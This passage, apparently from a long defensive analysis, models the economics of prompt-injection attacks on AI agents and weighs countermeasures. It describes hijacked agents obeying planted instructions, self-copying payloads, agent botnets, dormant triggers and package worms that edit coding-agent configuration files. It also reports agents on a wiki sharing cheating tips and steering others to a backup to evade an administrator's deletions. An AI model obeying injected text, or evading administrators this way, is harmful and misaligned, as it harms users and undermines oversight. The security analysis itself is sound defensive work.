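| Correlation between reads | Chance of at least one hijack | Average hijacks in campaigns that get any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 93% | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 75% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 11 |
| 1 | 1% | 300 |

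Correlation between agents' failures makes a single campaign less dangerous if one hijacked administrator is enough for a disaster, but more dangerous if the disaster requires many agents to fail at once, for example because each one guards a separate backup of the same data.

An attacker with several unrelated payloads can cancel much of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.1, ten such campaigns would have a 96 percent chance of hijacking at least one of the 300 agents. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that today's worms and botnets typically either always fail or always succeed against a given target, because they repeat the same attack. AI could let attackers vary each attempt, making failures more independent.

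No published study seems to have measured how access is distributed among agents, but individual cases show how uneven it can be. At Cline, an agent that sorted bug reports reportedly gave an attacker the means to reach about 4,000 machines. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the security company's scanner that ran Claude's malicious test package held credentials, which the model then used to get into further systems. Because that package contained ordinary code, the case is evidence about access but doesn't show whether agents obey injected instructions.

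### Machines that act together

A machine that is worth almost nothing to an attacker can still do damage as one of many. In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over several hundred thousand cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. That October, it flooded Dyn, a company that many websites relied on to direct visitors to their servers, with traffic. Many people couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

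Spira and colleagues argue that an attacker could build a botnet from agents that can use a terminal. The attacker would use the payload to instruct each agent to install a program that gives the attacker control of the machine. The attacker could then use the machines for ransomware, cryptocurrency mining or flooding attacks like Mirai's.

The researchers demonstrated individual takeovers on their own machines. In one set of tests, they installed a malicious skill on three personal assistants and then asked the assistants to use it. The assistants gave away control of the terminal in 44 of 50 trials. All six failures involved GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused. The rest of the scenario is still conjecture:

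| Step | Mirai | Agent botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a machine | Happened | Demonstrated on the researchers' machines |
| Reach many strangers' machines | Several hundred thousand | Inferred from how often agents fetch invented names |
| Find new victims automatically | Infected devices searched for others | Not part of the proposed attack |
| Attack a target together | Disrupted major websites | Conjecture |

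The running example's 100 hijacked machines would make a weak botnet. If each could send 10 megabits per second, together they would send one gigabit per second, which a commercial protection service can easily absorb. An attack a thousand times larger would need 100,000 machines, or ten million eligible reads at a 1 percent success rate. If agents were as easy to hijack as the five coding assistants tested earlier, where 35 of 100 requests led to a takeover, about 290,000 requests would be enough. The attacker could collect the machines gradually from several carriers, because a program installed outside a temporary environment keeps running after a platform removes the text.

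Agents could also act at the same time without a botnet. Matsuoka describes a scenario where a popular skill or a shared memory contains a dormant instruction, and a later message activates it everywhere. Laboratory experiments have demonstrated each part separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence as of August 5, 2026. The delay would help the attacker, because victims can't report damage that hasn't happened yet. In the earlier example where victims made half of all reports, losing those reports would double the expected number of hijacks before the first report, from 10 to 20.

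### Payloads that copy themselves

A hijacked agent that can send messages or edit files may also plant the payload in new carriers. Let R be the average number of new hijacks that each hijack causes. If R is 0.5, the 100 original hijacks lead to 50 more, which lead to 25, and so on. For each original hijack, the total is:

S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying every term by R gives the same series without the initial 1, so RS = S − 1. If R is below 1, solving for S gives:

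S = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Multiplier | Total hijacks | Profit in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | −$1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 125 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | $3,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | $35,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | $395,000 |

Even a small amount of copying can make a losing campaign break even. Near R = 1, a slight improvement in the payload can greatly increase the total number of hijacks. At R = 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before, so the expected total grows without limit. Above 1, the generations grow until the payload runs out of susceptible agents or defenders bring R down. With R at 2, the tenth generation after the original 100 hijacks would have about 100,000. An outbreak that starts small can still die out by chance. If the number of new hijacks caused by each hijacked agent follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two, a chain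 that starts from one agent dies out about 20 percent of the time.

R is the number of new eligible reads each hijack produces, multiplied by the success rate. At a 1 percent success rate, each hijacked agent must cause 100 eligible reads before anyone cleans up its copies for R to reach 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Kephart and White's older finding that a computer virus persists only above a threshold set by how often machines come into contact and how quickly people clean them.

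Measuring R within one kind of agent can miss an outbreak. Suppose each hijacked email assistant hijacks, on average, 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents, and each hijacked coding agent hijacks 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. R is 0.6 within each group but 1.1 overall. Matsuoka gives a similar example, with a combined R of 1.092, and calculates that isolating agents and restricting what they can save would reduce it to 0.381.

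In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated an early self-copying payload, Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. They built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up related ones when it wrote a new email. The payload contained instructions for the model to copy the payload into the new email, along with private information from other messages. In tests on the emails of 20 Enron employees, about one in five replies or expanded drafts contained both the payload and private data.

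That one-in-five figure is a rate per email, so R would also depend on how many emails went to people with a similar assistant that didn't already have the payload. Schneier on Security calls the spread "sublinear," presumably because each email infected fewer than one new assistant on average. In a separate test of 20 successive emails, where the assistant always retrieved the payload, copying succeeded more than 90 percent of the time until the eleventh email and then became less reliable. The models date from 2024, and the researchers tested only their own email program.

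In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant, on an isolated network. Their payload had to get an agent to save it in a startup file, carry out its instructions after a restart, and pass it to another agent. All three steps succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 84 percent of trials with the most compliant model. The researchers multiplied the 84 percent rate by an assumed five contacts per round to estimate a reproduction number (R) of 4.2.

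At a 1 percent success rate, five contacts would give an R of only 0.05 per round. The measured rates were high partly because an infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight messages each. The researchers also expect slower spread on real networks, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice suspicious requests.

Chains averaged 4.1 steps out of a maximum of five when agents shared a link, and 4.8 when they recommended a skill. When agents had to write out the payload themselves, the wording drifted and chains averaged three steps. Links and skills copied better because every victim fetched the same file. Removing that file would stop the spread, but text that agents write themselves has no single source for a platform to delete.

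OpenAI found self-copying payloads in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The vulnerable models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, copied the payloads into emails, files or workplace messages. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports that the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI now includes such payloads in training.

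AI agents have already left text for one another on a public website without any attacker involved. In 2026, researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German programmers' wiki, including tips for cheating on tasks, according to a Reuters story recounted in 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026). When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent directed others to a backup whose name began with ZZZ. An attacker who hijacked agents with similar access could use the same kind of page to spread the injection.

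### Worms in software packages

Package worms already spread on a large scale, mainly through ordinary code. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, which infected 796 npm packages in November 2025. It stole credentials and spread without a central server. It was designed to destroy files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen.

Later worms also changed the configuration files of coding agents. Some added hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically, for instance when a session starts, so the model has no chance to refuse them. Others added rules, which are text instructions that only take effect if the model follows them.

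*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) examines a June 2026 case in which the Miasma worm added five files that could launch the same malicious program. Four used commands that ordinary software runs, and the fifth asked Cursor's agent to run the program. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven such launchers across the campaign and 121 affected repositories. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), the worm also reached 73 Microsoft repositories, and a related worm planted configuration files through the keyv packages in August.

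These totals don't show how well planted instructions spread, because the same infections included code that ran without a model having to follow any instructions. To measure that spread, researchers would have to count the infections that began when an agent followed a rules file.

Suppose a stolen credential lets a worm change 20 repositories, and five developers open each one. If code runs in half of those 100 cases and every run leads to a new infection, R (the average number of new infections each infection causes) is 50. If the worm instead relies on an instruction that agents follow 1 percent of the time, R is 1.

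A third kind of worm uses a language model to plan its break-ins, so the victim doesn't need to have an agent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested one on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, according to Matsuoka.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

Governments that want access and vandals who want damage don't have to break even, so they can ask how many hijacks their budget will buy. In the running example, each hijack costs $50, $10 more than a thief would earn from it. The popular package that cost $150,000 to break into would provide 2,000 hijacks from two million reads, at $75 each, which a government might consider cheap.

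But reach, detection and success rates limit these attackers too. If the popular package stayed infected for only eight hours, the attacker would get about 22 hijacks, at roughly $6,800 each. A government that wants long-term access also loses more than a vandal does when someone reports the attack, because the victims may find and remove whatever the payload installed.

In July 2025, someone put an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. Matsuoka reports that a syntax error stopped it from running. Like the hidden line in jqwik, the instruction would have earned its author nothing even if it had worked. Morris II also sent the stolen information to the victims' contacts rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues suggest that someone might use it to embarrass people or spread propaganda.

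Attackers who don't need income can also wait. Miessler speculates in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that a criminal or government may be compiling lists of email addresses and web forms to attack once most people have agents reading their messages. Waiting would increase the number of eligible reads, but it would also give developers time to make models more resistant.

### How likely is a mass event?

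There are good reasons to doubt that planted instructions will cause a catastrophe soon. Platforms usually remove malicious packages within hours or days, many agents have little access, and some ask a person before they act. Nobody seems to have confirmed a mass event caused by agents following planted instructions.

Each of these protections has gaps. Removing one carrier doesn't remove its copies, and the Hades worm could delete a victim's files if someone cancelled the stolen credential too soon. Fogel therefore advises defenders to isolate the machine and remove the worm first, which takes time. Low average access doesn't keep the total harm small if one administrator's agent can do most of the damage.

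Human approval can fail because people get used to approving. Fogel notes that developers trust their colleagues' repositories by habit, and that build servers often have the warnings turned off. Spira and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on human review as agents become more autonomous. Zhang, Wei and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then went back to an older version. In their tests, running tools in an isolated environment stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 public configuration files they could read enabled this protection. Only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so the share of all users who have it enabled could be higher.

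The lack of a mass event suggests that one is unlikely in any given campaign, but it can't rule out a small chance. If attackers had run 50 serious, independent campaigns without causing a mass event, the chance per campaign could still be as high as 6 percent at 95 percent confidence. But attackers who want scale can already use package worms.

Lohn calculates that if each defence fails independently, adding a few more can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks. If a second check stops nine-tenths of the hijacks that would otherwise succeed, the success rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of at least one hijack among the 300 administrators' agents falls from 95 to 26 percent. A third check of the same quality would reduce that chance to 3 percent. But if the checks use similar models, they may all miss the same payload.

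## Where intervention costs the attacker most

Halving any one of the five quantities on the income side of the profit equation halves the attacker's revenue, but the burden on defenders varies greatly. Some reductions take one line in a settings file, while others leave an agent unable to do most of its work. Two defences may also stop the same attacks, and the attacker may find a cheap way around either one.

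### Fewer hijacks or fewer campaigns

Raising the placement cost has a different effect from cutting revenue. Suppose three attackers each face a placement cost of $5,000 and earn $40 per hijack, and none launches a campaign expected to lose money. The table shows how many agents they hijack under three interventions. All the values are assumptions.

| Revenue at the start | Hijacks at the start | Placement cost doubled | Payout halved | Success rate halved |
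|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| $100,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Total | 3,150 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Each intervention stops the smallest campaign, which was close to break-even. If the placement cost doubles, the other two attackers pay more but hijack as many agents as before. Halving the payout doesn't reduce their hijacks either, although the victims may keep more of their money. Only halving the success rate protects victims of these two campaigns, and it protects half of them. If the attacker wants to cause damage instead of making money, halving the payout achieves nothing, and doubling the placement cost helps only if the attacker has a limited budget.

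Google made its accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market after studying how criminals register them in bulk (Google, 2015). A similar rise would deter a broadcast attacker only if accounts made up most of the cost of placing the injection and the expected revenue exceeded that cost by less than 30 to 40 percent.

Adding independent defences helps less if the attacker can study them one at a time. Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. Suppose two checks each miss one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns nothing between attempts needs about 10,000 tries to get past both. An attacker who finds a way past the first check, keeps it, and then works on the second needs only about 200. A broadcast attacker can rent a copy of the agent and practise this way against any defence that runs on it, such as its model or filter, but not against a stranger who has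 to approve a payment.

### Before an agent reads the text

Registries and marketplaces can scan uploads for planted instructions, but a scan covers only what exists at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill's own files never change, but a package it depends on later turns malicious. Reviewers can't detect this in advance because the package isn't malicious yet. A skill's author can prevent this with almost no effort by naming an exact version of each package. A malicious author has no reason to do so, so the marketplace would have to require it. Web pages are harder to protect because their owners can change them at any time without going through a registry.

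Platforms can also reserve the names that models invent. Spira and colleagues found those names by asking models to fetch trending projects, and a platform can run the same requests before an attacker does. One wrong name accounted for 38 of 40 requests for a popular skill on ClawHub, so reserving it would have left an attacker with only much rarer mistakes to exploit. In the earlier comparison of carriers, an invented name brought in 20,000 reads and a profit of $300. If the next-best name attracted a fifth as many reads, the attacker's revenue would be $160, for a net loss of $340. The platform would have to repeat the work as new projects became popular, but a few hundred requests to a model cost very little.

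The best data on defences at this stage concern release delays, or cooldowns, which make a tool wait before it installs a new version of a package. Santos-Grueiro compared delays of different lengths using the 41 releases from documented attacks mentioned earlier and a larger set of 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages. For the larger set, the date of the public security advisory is used as a proxy for the date of removal.

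| Delay | Releases kept out, documented attacks | Versions with an advisory by then, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 | 90% |

In both sets, most of the effect comes from the first day. The larger set is probably a better guide to an ordinary attack, because people write detailed accounts of attacks on famous packages, which have many users to notice a problem. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports a smaller count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

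A delay helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners do this. Scanners that look for malicious code may miss a planted sentence, so the percentages above are probably too high for broadcast injection. In the jqwik case, a user came across the hidden line because an automatic update had installed the release within two days. If every user had waited three days, users would have found the line later.

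In the detection model, people who wait before installing a release can depend heavily on people who don't. In the earlier example with 10,000 eligible reads an hour, a report rate of 0.1 percent and a 24-hour removal lag, the attacker gets about 2,410 hijacks. If 99 percent of readers wait three days, the others still produce 100 eligible reads an hour. Their first report comes after about 10 hours, and the platform removes the text a day later. The attacker gets 34 hijacks, all from readers who didn't wait. If 99.9 percent wait, the first report takes about 100 hours on average, and by then those who waited have started to install the release. If everyone waits and no scanner checks the release, the campaign starts three days late.

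Delaying an update can do harm when the release is an urgent fix. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious and a three-day delay avoids 80 percent of these. Waiting then prevents a compromise in 0.008 percent of updates. If a release fixes a flaw that attackers exploit on 0.1 percent of unpatched machines each day, waiting three days allows a compromise on about 0.3 percent of them, nearly 40 times that rate. These inputs are assumptions, but they show why a sensible delay policy exempts security fixes. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default for ordinary updates but doesn't apply the delay to security updates. Someone other than the publisher has to decide what counts as a security fix, since an attacker would call a malicious release urgent.

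A waiting period makes the attacker's job harder because the payload has to go unnoticed for days instead of only two hours. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that some malware can outlast any waiting period, and that developers will find ways around a rule that slows everything down. The first point is right, and GitHub makes it too.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that attackers can easily evade. The package manager pnpm can refuse a release that carries weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases did. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. It also blocked the latest versions of 16 popular packages, or 1.6 percent of those tested. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those failures. Many projects responded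 by exempting that fix, and 290 exempted whole packages, which would also let in an attacker's release. The rule is still useful alongside a short delay, because it flagged all five malicious releases that a one-day delay would have missed.

### While the agent reads

Once the text reaches an agent, the attacker's income depends on the success rate. In the test of real web instructions, models given a page's HTML instead of plain text followed the instructions less than half as often, though long pages then caused more errors. Training can achieve more. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that extra training on a small open model reduced attack success from 4.2 to 0.9 percent on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 25 to 32 percent. The margins of error are wide and the model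 has only 8 billion parameters, but the result shows that an agent can become more secure without becoming less useful.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences on the same five models, using the attacks described earlier that influence a decision in the user's own task. The table shows how many times each defence halved the attack success rate, so a fall from 17 percent to 4.25 percent would count as two.

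| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Halvings | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text that comes from tools | 15.6% | 0.1 | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 0.7 | 98.5% |
| DRIFT filter | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 1.4 | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 1.3 | 88.9% |
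| ARGUS | Requires trustworthy evidence for each change | 9.8% | 0.8 | 78.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tools and their inputs | 15.4% | 0.1 | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks the source of every value | 1.3% | 3.7 | 13.3% |

The DRIFT filter offers the best trade-off, cutting successful attacks by more than half without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Adding DRIFT's second layer lowered task completion by nine percentage points and stopped no more attacks, so multiplying the separately measured effects of two defences could badly overstate their combined effect.

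An attacker can respond to the filter by rewording the payload from a command to a false claim. The filter cut the success rate of text that told the agent what outcome to pursue from 15.0 to 2.4 percent. The rate for text that misstated the current situation, such as the size of an authorised refund, fell only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent. But a false refund amount can mislead only an agent handling that kind of refund, while a command to send money can be tried on any agent with a wallet. A filter that stops only commands would therefore leave a broadcast attacker with payloads that suit far fewer agents.

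CaMeL comes from a family of designs that don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, states their common principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their designs give up some of an agent's flexibility.

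*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies this idea. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. In the swimming pool example, the first model would plan to read the page, find Saturday's opening time and make one calendar entry. The line about the otter could not add a second entry. A wrong opening time on the page could still end up in the calendar, because the plan takes the time from that page.

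According to the same paper, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found very few successful attacks, but their agents completed only 13.3 percent of ordinary tasks. Their rules required important values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields, but many tasks depended on details the agent discovered along the way. The attack rate was also low partly because the agents did so little. They suffered a thirteenth as many successful attacks as undefended agents and completed a seventh as many tasks, so successful attacks per completed task fell by a little under half.

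CaMeL also needs documentation of what each tool returns, because the first model writes its plan before any results come back. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents were reasonably useful only with this documentation, and describes writing it as a modest, one-time job. That is realistic for a company's own tools but much less so for an agent that browses arbitrary websites.

The results were worse when agents worked through a command line. *INFUSE* tested a control modelled on CaMeL and a version of Progent with five models, and neither produced a statistically significant reduction in attacks. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 percent in three of the four models for which it was measured. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the two controls. A model trained to resist injections did become safer. One likely difficulty for the controls is that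 a command line can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that allows the work and blocks the attack.

### After a hijack

Narrow permissions reduce the share of eligible reads. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, such limits did little because the attacks used tools that the task already needed and changed only an amount or a recipient. Broadcast payloads are less likely to match the task, so many would fail against an agent that can read prices but can't pay. Separating permissions is easier for a shopping assistant than for a coding agent whose work requires a terminal.

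Approval rules can protect the most dangerous actions without interrupting everything else. *LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defence on OpenClaw with rules for cryptocurrency wallets, private information and email accounts, among other things. Over 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The defence blocked one and sent eight for review, or about one review for every 15 tasks. The OpenClaw user who gave up after spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals might have tolerated that. But the tasks may have included few payments, and the test didn't measure how often people would approve a payment that a hijacked agent requested.

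A spending limit caps the attacker's income even if people approve carelessly. In the running example, 20 of the 100 hijacks bring in $200 each, for a total of $4,000. If agents can spend at most $10 without approval and users refuse any larger payment, the attacker would earn at most $1,000 if all 100 hijacked agents paid once. A per-payment limit would be weaker because the payload could direct an agent to make several small payments, so the limit should cover total spending over time.

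Short-lived credentials reduce the share of thefts that attackers can turn into money. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who takes a day to sort through stolen files. Attackers can respond by automating the sorting, and the expiry doesn't protect against anything the agent does within the hour. This defence works best against attackers who still sort the files by hand.

Better reporting would limit how long the attack lasts. An agent's warning normally reaches only its user, but agent vendors could send warnings directly to the registry or platform that hosts the carrier. Someone would have to check them, because false alarms would be common and a malicious competitor could report a harmless package. For popular carriers, the platform would also have to remove the injected text faster, as the earlier calculation showed.

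### The banks behind the spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) compared points of intervention against spam by tracing it from the link in an email to the shop's domain name, its web host and the bank that received the payment. The researchers placed orders by credit card and asked the card issuer where the money had gone. The 76 purchases they could trace this way led to 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

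Domain registration was concentrated too, with almost 40 percent of the names registered through a single company. But a spammer could replace a domain within minutes for a few dollars. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. How hard a resource was to replace therefore mattered as well as the number of suppliers.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) then measured what happened when companies put pressure on these banks. A drug maker or software company would buy its own product from a suspect shop and complain to the card network, which identified the shop's bank and demanded action, with fines if the bank failed to comply. The researchers followed 40 sales programmes for medicines and counterfeit software over two years through 429 successful orders, and obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a handful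 of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The next table shows what the researchers found when they reordered from a programme after one of its accounts was no longer in use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

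Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, and only slightly increased the share that stopped taking orders. Changing banks was expensive because banks typically held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million. A test purchase cost the complainant a few tens of dollars.

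Persistent complaints did far more damage than occasional ones. One large software manufacturer pursued every programme that sold counterfeits and every new account they opened. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that received complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that received none. A participant in an underground forum wrote that all such software programmes had closed, but at least two survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left it with no right to complain about them.

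The pharmacies found more workarounds. Some labelled their sales as groceries or cosmetics, or replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones. Others demanded identity documents to screen out test purchases, but this also drove away customers. One advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of orders still went through. By all accounts, programmes that switched to PayPal or Bitcoin were unsuccessful.

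*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) later concluded that payment intervention could also work against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Undermining their payment system could limit what they did and make it riskier for them to accept payments.

### Payouts with and without a chokepoint

Card payments by hijacked agents pass through the same kind of bank account. The $3 licence page that Zscaler found accepted cards, so a security company could let a test agent pay the fee, identify the bank and complain. If the attacker then had to find a new bank, they would need to recover the cost of switching from $3 payments. This would work less well against an attacker who uses many small payment-service accounts, each of which takes in little before it closes.

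Cryptocurrency removes the bank from the transfer, and agents may make it a better option for criminals than it was in 2012. McCoy and colleagues thought that the success of other payment methods depended on how familiar and convenient customers found them. A shopper who wanted pills might not have owned any Bitcoin, but an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can already pay with it. The most practical intervention may therefore be on the victim's side, where the wallet provider can set spending limits or refuse to pay reported addresses. Exchanges may also be able to stop the attacker from converting the coins into cash. But a new address costs almost nothing, so attackers can easily replace blocked addresses, as they do with domains that are taken down.

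Banks have little reason to act against ranking manipulation, because a shop that plants text to get its kettle recommended receives ordinary payments from willing customers. A marketplace could remove the seller or lower its ranking, which would be a serious penalty for an established business but a minor one for a seller with several accounts. On the open web, the company that runs the shopping agent would have to exclude the site.

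Defenders can cut off the use of stolen credentials through the company that issued them, which can cancel a key as soon as someone reports the theft. Attackers who only want to destroy data have no payout to block, so defenders have to reduce the number of eligible reads or the success rate.

### Who pays for protection

Many of these defences protect people other than those who pay for them. A package registry pays to scan uploads, while the savings go to the owners of agents that might have read the payload. PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who protects far more people than PyPI could charge.

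Model makers are in a better position, because customers may pay for a model that resists attacks. But a model's resistance, or lack of it, also affects people who don't use that model. As the earlier example of a mixed population showed, a few agents with a weak model can make a campaign profitable, and the same campaign also hijacks agents with a strong one. The maker of the weak model doesn't pay for the losses of the strong model's users.

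Customers notice at once when a secure agent fails to complete a task, but not when an attack fails. A vendor that adopted something like CaMeL for a general assistant would therefore probably lose customers to one that didn't. Vendors have more incentive to adopt a secure design for a narrow product, such as an agent that pays invoices, where a single theft could cost more than many incomplete tasks.

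Users benefit directly from release delays, yet few chose them when they were optional. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted Dependabot's delay in the first ten months. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could determine the motive, and the most common setting was seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default, which protects projects even if they don't know about the danger. It also means fewer people install releases early and discover problems, so scanning by registries and security companies becomes more important.

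The card networks dealt with a similar problem by putting some of the cost on the seller's bank, which could close the seller's account. If a customer disputes a charge and the seller has disappeared, that bank has to cover it. In 2011 Visa added stricter rules and larger fines for banks whose customers sold illegal goods. A bank that closed a spammer's account therefore protected itself as well as the public.

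A comparable rule for agents would make the payment company or the agent vendor cover the loss when a hijacked agent pays a stranger. This would encourage those companies to add spending limits and approval rules, which they can provide more cheaply than users can, but it could also make them too cautious. Many banks refuse high-risk sellers, and a payment company that had to cover agents' mistakes might stop agents from buying from small or new shops. The rule would not help victims of data theft or deletion, where no payment company is involved.

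### Five interventions in the running example

The final table applies five interventions to the running example, one at a time. The attacker already loses $1,000 without them, so the last column shows how many reads the carrier would need for the attacker to break even.

| Intervention | Measured | Assumed | Revenue | Profit | Reads to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All inputs | $4,000 | −$1,000 | 125,000 |
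| More expensive accounts | Google accounts cost 30–40% more | Placement cost rises by 35% | $4,000 | −$2,750 | 169,000 |
| One-day release delay | 76% of malicious npm versions had an advisory within a day | People find planted text as quickly, and half of readers wait | $2,480 | −$2,520 | 202,000 |
| Injection filter (DRIFT) | Success fell from 17.0% to 6.6% | Same proportional fall here, and every agent uses it | $1,553 | −$3,447 | 322,000 |
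| Approval of payments | Nothing | Users refuse nine payments in ten | $400 | −$4,600 | 1,250,000 |
| Isolation (CaMeL) | Success fell from 17.0% to 1.3% | Same proportional fall here, and every agent uses it | $306 | −$4,694 | 1,635,000 |

CaMeL reduces the attacker's revenue more than any other single defense, but in the test that produced this figure it also prevented agents from completing most of their work. Combining a filter with payment approval would reduce revenue further, to about $155, if the two worked independently and users refused nine payments in ten. The filter did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, and approval would interrupt only purchases. Against theft, this combination looks like the better choice for a general-purpose agent. It would still leave about 39 agents hijacked, compared with eight under CaMeL, so it would protect much less well against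 a payload that deletes files.
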